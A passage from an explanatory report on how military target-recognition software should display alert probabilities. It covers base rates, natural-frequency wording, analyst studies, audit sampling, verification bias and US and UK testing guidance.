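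Enemies were common in that experiment, so the estimates did not have to account for a low base rate. In the field, an uncorrected estimate beside a distant figure could do more harm, because it would make the soldier less cautious where most contacts are harmless.

Small layout choices also affect results, though not consistently. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing uncertainty about a target's identity on a digital map. Users understood the situation better with a permanent label than with a dot that revealed the probabilities when they hovered over it, although the sample was small. In the DST Group review, adding written confidence to a symbol that already showed uncertainty made people worse at identifying targets, perhaps because it overloaded them. It seems sensible to show one figure, keep it visible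 and not repeat it in a second form.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that students made more accurate decisions, made them faster and found the task easier when they could see how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. For target recognition, an equivalent display might show the cropped image, the second most likely type and the reason the software ruled it out. This might not help operators catch false alerts, since the students also agreed with the software more readily in general and were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

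### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in the 1990s that people reason better about probabilities when they see counts of cases, known as natural frequencies. The last row of the table of labels uses such counts. The reader only has to add 45 and 199 and compare 45 with the total, because the counts already include the prevalence. With percentages, the reader has to know that 90% and 2% refer to groups of very different sizes.

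Natural frequencies improve people's answers, but only modestly. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined dozens of experiments and found that about 4% of people solved problems like the Harvard question when the numbers were percentages, compared with about 24% when they were natural frequencies. In Mike and Hazzan's study of machine learning students, who chose from a list of answers, the gap was only eight percentage points.

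Training can do more. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people to translate percentages into counts in under two hours, and the benefit was still there weeks later. Mandel (2015) tested 43 intelligence analysts on similar sets of problems before and after short instruction in structuring this kind of information. After the instruction, their probability judgments were closer to Bayes' rule, and they were more likely to choose the category they had rated as more probable. The second test immediately followed the instruction, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, and the problems were on paper, not on a live display.

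An operator doesn't need to solve the problem, however, if the display gives the answer. The designer then only has to choose between writing "18%" and "18 of every 100 alerts here are hostile". Experiments on solving the Harvard question provide little evidence about that choice. The best reason to use the longer version is that it names the group the number applies to. Someone who reads "18%" beside a box can mistake it for the hit rate, the software's confidence or the chance of a successful strike, but "18 of every 100 alerts" is hard to misread in these ways. A designer could write the corrected score the same way, as "Of 100 contacts here with a score like this, about 9 are hostile."

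Du and colleagues used percentages and suggested natural frequencies as a next step. Schuler's dissertation followed up with a frequency format and a group that received no figures in advance. People who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who did not. All participants saw the outcome of each trial, so a display may be more useful in the field, where analysts rarely learn whether they were right.

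Dots and icons can also show counts, but when targets are rare, the display needs enough of them to show small probabilities. Gardony and colleagues' row of ten dots rounded every estimate to the nearest 10%, so a contact with a 9% chance of being hostile would light one dot, and a contact with a 4% chance would light none, as if it were certainly friendly. A grid of 100 dots would show both probabilities, though it might be too small to read beside a moving target.

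Showing only the prevalence seems the least promising of the accurate options. The Harvard doctors and Mike and Hazzan's students were given the prevalence, and many still answered 95%. Participants in von Felten and colleagues' study did take some account of rarity, since they chose dengue less often than a cold. The prevalence is useful to whoever sets the threshold or updates the other figures, but an analyst with a few minutes for each alert is unlikely to do the multiplication needed to use it.

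### When a low figure makes people miss targets

Telling operators that the predictive value is poor has a drawback. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, by Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force searched radar images that each contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets. In some blocks, red rectangles marked the objects picked out by simulated recognition software. The experimenters told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were real targets. The analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without the rectangles.

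| Share of marked objects that were real | Targets found with the software | Targets found without it | False alarms with the software | False alarms without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With a figure of 33%, the analysts found fewer targets than they did with no software. Setter and colleagues found no change in the analysts' ability to tell targets from other objects at any level. The figures only changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target.

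Judging more strictly and marking fewer objects could have been right if most of the objects in the images were harmless and both kinds of error were equally bad. Setter and colleagues don't report how many of the objects were targets. But an analyst looking for missile launchers usually cares more about missing a target than about examining a false alarm. In the running example, if an 18% label made analysts confirm 60% of the real alerts they examined instead of 80%, they would confirm 27 hostile vehicles instead of 36.

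Of these experiments, only this one had serving specialists search sensor images with a stated predictive value, so it deserves more weight than its size suggests. The lowest stated value was 33%, almost twice that of the running example. No condition gave analysts the same rectangles without a stated value, so the drop could come from the value, the many wrong rectangles or both.

Easy access to the evidence seems to be the best protection against unanswered alarms. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, varying the share of real alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check an alarm and half or fewer were real, most of them left a substantial number unanswered. When they could look at the underlying data, this happened far less, even when checking took more effort. Having another task to do also affected the result, so a unit short of analysts can't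 count on the same protection.

A designer can also show the recommended action with the probability. An alert with an 18% chance of being real is 18 times as likely to be real as the 1% threshold for a closer look requires, but "18%" on its own looks like a reason to move on. "Check this contact: about 18 of every 100 alerts here are hostile" gives the same probability and the action that follows from it. This wording is inferred from the experiments, none of which tested it, so a designer should compare it with the plain figure before relying on it.

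### Keeping the figure current

Any label that depends on prevalence can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. In the earlier example, after strikes left 30 wrecks among the targets, 7% of alerts were live hostile vehicles. A display that nobody had updated would still show 18%. An analyst would be right to check the alerts at either figure, so the error would only waste effort and perhaps lead to a few strikes on wrecks.

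An outdated figure does more damage when targets become common. If an attack begins and the traffic comes to resemble the depot's, 92% of alerts are real. A crew that still sees 18% on the screen may put the alerts at the bottom of its list, and the software will appear to support that choice. Getty and colleagues' participants adjusted their responses to the share of warnings that were real, so a crew shown no figure might notice the change from experience. A permanent figure could slow that learning.

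The label therefore needs to state which contacts it covers and when someone last updated it, for example "all vehicles in the province, past seven days". It should also show the uncertainty in the figure. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 contacts that included five hostile vehicles gave a range of 7% to 35% for the share of alerts that are real. "Between 7 and 35 of every 100" is clumsy, but "18.4%" would suggest more precision than the sample supports.

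The display's maintainers also need a rule for when to withdraw the figure. After a major strike, an attack warning or a move to a new area, the old figure no longer describes the mix of objects being observed. The display could then drop the percentage, keep the contacts in order of their scores and show "share of real alerts unknown: check before acting". It should not go back to the raw "95%", because operators would see the most misleading label when they know least about what is on the ground.

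## Testing the display and auditing alerts in service

Testing the display with operators before it enters service can catch labels that seem clear to the designer but mislead analysts. A figure that was right when the display entered service may be wrong a month later, which a regular audit of alerts can catch. Both methods give wrong results if the contacts checked differ from those operators face.

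### Testing at the prevalence of the mission

Suppose a supplier tests the software in the running example on 100 hostile and 100 harmless contacts. The software raises 90 correct alerts and two false ones, so 98% of its alerts are correct, compared with 18% in the province. Cazares considers a half-and-half test cost-effective, as long as managers recalculate the predictive value for a realistic prevalence.

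The calculation is sound, but a test with only 100 harmless contacts gives an imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Two false alarms in 100 contacts could come from a true rate of 0.3% or 6%, and at a prevalence of 0.5% those rates give predictive values of 60% and 7%. Uncertainty in the hit rate matters much less. Ninety alerts on 100 hostile contacts could come from a true rate of 83% or 94%, but with the false-alarm rate held at 2%, the predictive value would only range from 17% to 19%. A supplier with a fixed test budget should therefore spend most of it on harmless contacts.

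Testing operators takes more work than testing software, because a person has to look at every item. With 60 hostile items, a tester can measure a confirmation rate of 80% to within about ten percentage points. The total number of items needed to include 60 hostile ones depends on the operator's job.

| What the operator looks at | Share that are hostile | Items needed to include 60 hostile ones |
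|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 120 |
| Alerts only | 18% | about 330 |
| Every contact | 0.5% | 12,000 |
| Contacts without an alert | 0.05% | about 117,000 |

A test for analysts who handle only alerts can be realistic without the rest of the traffic, which they never see, as long as about 18% of the test alerts are real. The false alerts should be ones the software raised on data like the mission's, because ordinary harmless vehicles are easier to dismiss.

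Comparing two displays needs a larger test. If 12 analysts each handle 100 alerts with each display, they will see about 220 real alerts per display. That is roughly enough to detect whether a new label lowers the share of real alerts they confirm from 80% to 70%. At ten minutes an alert, the test would take each analyst about 33 hours, most of a working week. Half of the analysts should start with the new display and half with the old one, so that practice doesn't favour either.

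### Test sets full of targets change the readers

A study of breast screening suggests that people behave differently as prevalence changes. A tester who finds 330 alerts too many could use the balanced set for people as well and correct the result for prevalence afterwards, but that correction assumes that people behave the same way at any prevalence.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening programme. Half were from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Radiologists had originally read the mammograms during routine screening of the general population, where cancer is rare. For the study, other radiologists read all 758 as one list. Both times, two radiologists read each mammogram, and it counted as flagged if either flagged it.

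| | Original screening | Study list, half with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 241 of 379 (64%) | 318 of 379 (84%) |
| Healthy women flagged | 17 of 379 (4%) | 126 of 379 (33%) |
| All examinations flagged | 258 of 758 (34%) | 444 of 758 (59%) |

Nobody had told the study's readers how common cancer was in the list. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed and, without realising it, became more willing to flag cases.

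The study also differed from the original readings in ways other than prevalence. The original readers knew each woman's biopsy history and any symptom she had reported. The study's readers did not, and they had no earlier mammograms, which can help a radiologist dismiss a mark that hasn't changed for years. A false flag in the study also sent no healthy woman back to hospital. Any of these differences could make readers flag more freely, so the study can't show how much of the change came from prevalence. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed far more tools when tools were rare, is also consistent with an effect of prevalence.

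If 0.5% of screened women had cancer, the corrected predictive value would be about 7% using the rates from the original screening, but about 1% using the rates from the study. Correcting for prevalence after a balanced test is therefore reasonable for software with a fixed threshold, but not for the people who use it.

### What to measure and what counts as a pass

The tester should set pass marks before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The marks in this table are proposals for the running example, and no experiment has established them.

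| Measure | How to collect it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the operator states | Before any check, ask: "Of 100 alerts like this one, how many are hostile?" | Median between 7 and 35, and at most one of the 12 analysts usually says 50 or more |
| Checking | Log whether the operator opened the evidence before deciding | At least 95% of alerts |
| Decisions on real alerts | Share that the operator confirms | No more than ten points below the old display |
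| Decisions on false alerts | Share that the operator confirms | No higher than with the old display |
| Time | Minutes per alert, and alerts nobody opened | All 244 daily alerts opened in the hours the unit has |

The range of 7 to 35 is the uncertainty in the predictive value when it is estimated from a random sample of 1,000 contacts. Asking operators for a probability may prompt them to think about rarity when they otherwise wouldn't, so the tester should ask about only a few randomly chosen alerts. If the display shows a corrected score for each contact, the tester should ask about that individual contact and compare the answers with the corrected scores.

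Real and false alerts need separate rows because a single average can hide serious errors. When readers in the breast-screening study reread the same examinations six weeks later with an AI system's verdict, they dropped 168 flags they had raised without it. Of these, 111 were on healthy women and 57 on women with cancer. A report that "two-thirds of the changes were correct" would be true but would omit the 57 wrongly dropped cancers.

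The tester shouldn't tell operators after each alert whether they were right. Many laboratory experiments give this feedback, but analysts in the field rarely get it. The test should also end with a block of alerts in which nearly all are real, as in an attack, to measure how long operators take to respond to the change while the display still shows 18%.

If confirmed contacts can go straight to a strike, the whole procedure also has to meet the threshold from the cost rule. Suppose that threshold is 95%. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 60 confirmed contacts, none of them false. A procedure whose confirmations are right 99% of the time would pass this test only slightly more than half the time. The analysts in the running example, who confirm 36 real alerts and 20 false ones, would fail almost at once. A better label can't fix that, so the unit would need further independent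 evidence before each strike.

### Auditing alerts in service

An audit estimates the predictive value from the alerts that the software raises. The auditor draws alerts at random from the software's log, regardless of what the analysts decided about them, and uses better evidence than the software had to identify each contact. The auditor should not know the score or the analyst's decision, because either could influence the identification.

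Suppose 18 of 100 audited alerts turn out to be hostile. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, and a simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two hostile and two harmless contacts to the count:

adjusted share = (18 + 2) ÷ (100 + 4) = 0.192

margin = 1.96 × √(0.192 × 0.808 ÷ 104) = 0.076

Auditing 100 alerts gives an interval of about 12% to 27% for the share that are hostile. Sampling 1,000 contacts of all kinds gives a wider interval, 7% to 35%, and takes ten times as many checks. Auditing 400 alerts with the same share of hostile ones would give an interval of 15% to 22%, so halving the width takes four times as many checks.

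Contacts without an alert need an audit too, because otherwise nobody would notice if the software started to miss more targets. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 such contacts would contain at least one hostile vehicle about 40% of the time. If the hit rate fell from 90% to 50%, the sample would contain two or three on average. An audit would find at least two about 72% of the time after such a fall, and about 9% of the time if nothing was wrong. Finding two is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a single sample with no hostile vehicles is weak evidence that the software is working properly. Auditors can find more missed targets by sampling more heavily from contacts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and then weighting the results to match the real proportions.

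### Unresolved alerts and unverified strikes

Auditors won't be able to identify every contact, because a vehicle may drive into a tunnel or cloud may cover the road before anyone gets a second look. Suppose that of 100 audited alerts, 18 are hostile, 62 are harmless and 20 remain unresolved. Leaving out the unresolved alerts gives a predictive value of 18 of 80, or 23%, which is right only if they are hostile as often as the others. They may be hostile more often, since a crew with something to hide is more likely to disappear. It is safer to report the full range, from 18% if none of the 20 was hostile to 38% if all were. With sampling error, the range is 12% to 48%. The Metropolitan Police's "true unconfirmed" alerts should be reported the same way.

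Strikes often don't provide confirmed outcomes because nobody verifies the results. The site may be in enemy territory, the explosion may destroy the evidence, and the drone that could have watched may have moved to the next target. Estimates of Iran's launcher losses in June 2025 still differed widely after the war ended.

Checking only struck contacts also biases the result, even when every check is accurate. This is called verification bias. In the running example, analysts confirm 36 real alerts and 20 false ones. If the unit strikes all 56 contacts and auditors inspect every site, they will find that 64% were hostile. That is the predictive value of the software and the analysts together. If the display showed it as the share of software alerts that are real, it would be more than three times the true figure, because the analysts had already rejected 179 false alerts.

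Uneven evidence can raise the figure again. Suppose auditors can identify the wreck at 30 of the 36 hostile sites, because a burnt launcher is easy to recognise, but at only five of the 20 harmless ones. They would report that 30 of 35 strikes, or 86%, hit a hostile vehicle, and their record would omit 15 strikes on harmless vehicles.

The same bias can make the hit rate look perfect, because auditors who check only alerts know only about the hostile vehicles that the software flagged.

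Al-Bazzaz and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking every woman against a cancer registry, including those no radiologist had flagged. A military unit has no such registry, but it can reduce the problem by drawing the audit sample when the software raises the alerts, before anyone decides what to strike, and following those contacts even if an analyst dismisses them. This takes sensor time because, as Cazares notes, nobody knows the ground truth beforehand in operations. Following 100 vehicles for two hours each uses 200 hours of sensor time that a commander will want for other things.

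### When to recalculate

Some events should make the unit withdraw the figure at once and calculate it again.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New area | Prevalence and the kinds of harmless vehicle | Prevalence estimate, false-alarm rate and audit sample |
| New sensor, altitude or season | Hit rate, false-alarm rate and calibration | Tests on labelled images from the new conditions, then every figure on the display |
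| New software version, search phrase or threshold | The scores, or which scores trigger an alert | Calibration table, threshold and audit sample |
| New phase of the campaign | Prevalence, wrecks and decoys | Prevalence estimate and audit sample |

A lowered threshold is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. The manual check behind Lavender's reported 10% error rate, for example, could not cover names that officers added later by lowering the threshold.

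An audit can take too long to reveal a change. Suppose a unit audits ten random alerts a day, and strikes then leave so many wrecks that only 7% of alerts are live hostile vehicles. The unit would need about ten days of new checks before the interval clearly excluded 18%. A jump to 92% during an attack would show up within a day, but even that may be too slow for a crew.

Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas propose a faster check that needs no labels. For each new contact, the software calculates what share of the harmless contacts in its training data scored at least as high. If harmless contacts still look as they did in training, about a tenth of these results will fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. In the running example, about 1,000 of 10,000 contacts should fall below 0.1, give or take 60 by chance, and the 50 hostile vehicles can add only a few dozen. A count of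 1,500 would mean that harmless traffic had come to look more like targets and that the false-alarm rate had probably risen. The check can't detect a drop from 50 live vehicles to 20, because the wrecks still score like targets. A unit therefore needs the audit and the list of triggers as well as this check.

### What official test guidance requires

US rules require testers to measure the predictive value but don't set the prevalence at which they should measure it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires a test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, recall and precision (the predictive value). Its procedures don't mention prevalence, though they call for "operationally representative" test data, which testers could take to include rare targets or to mean only realistic weather and terrain. The manual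 also requires a plan for evaluating people and machines together, criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service, and timely detection of changes in the data.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that accuracy can be misleading when a model predicts rare events such as terrorist attacks. It also advises testers to keep monitoring a model, since performance can change with a new mission or when an adversary adapts. But its section on classification metrics doesn't explain that precision falls as targets become rarer, so a tester could follow it and, in good faith, report 98% precision from a balanced test.

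The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes decision aids that don't physically act, which would leave out many alert displays. It also says the department's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. This guidance may soon change, since GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

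Britain's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for AI developers and suppliers in 2026. According to *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, the handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and uses "system cards" to record a system's risks and environment. The summary doesn't cover prevalence, but a system card would be a sensible place to record it, along with the reference population.

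Testing of anti-drone systems has moved furthest towards a common standard. In March 2026 a task force of the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, released standard test guidelines, and the department's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026) announced the full unclassified version. *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* (Feeney, 2026) describes an event that May where 17 companies tried their systems against more than a dozen types of drone. Army engineers compared each company's data with the drones' actual flight paths, which is a good way to establish what was really there.

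However, an event full of mock attacks is a poor guide to how often a system will give false alerts at a quiet base. Even if a system had watched the sky around the clock for ten days without a false alert, its true false-alert rate could still be one every 80 hours. At a base that sees one hostile drone a month, that rate would produce nine false alerts for each real one.

A programme office can specify the prevalence in its own contract. Cazares advises managers to set requirements for the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and both predictive values, and to take prevalence into account when setting and testing the last two. The software in the running example would meet a requirement for "precision of at least 90%" on a balanced test set, but would fail it if the contract specified a prevalence of 0.5%.
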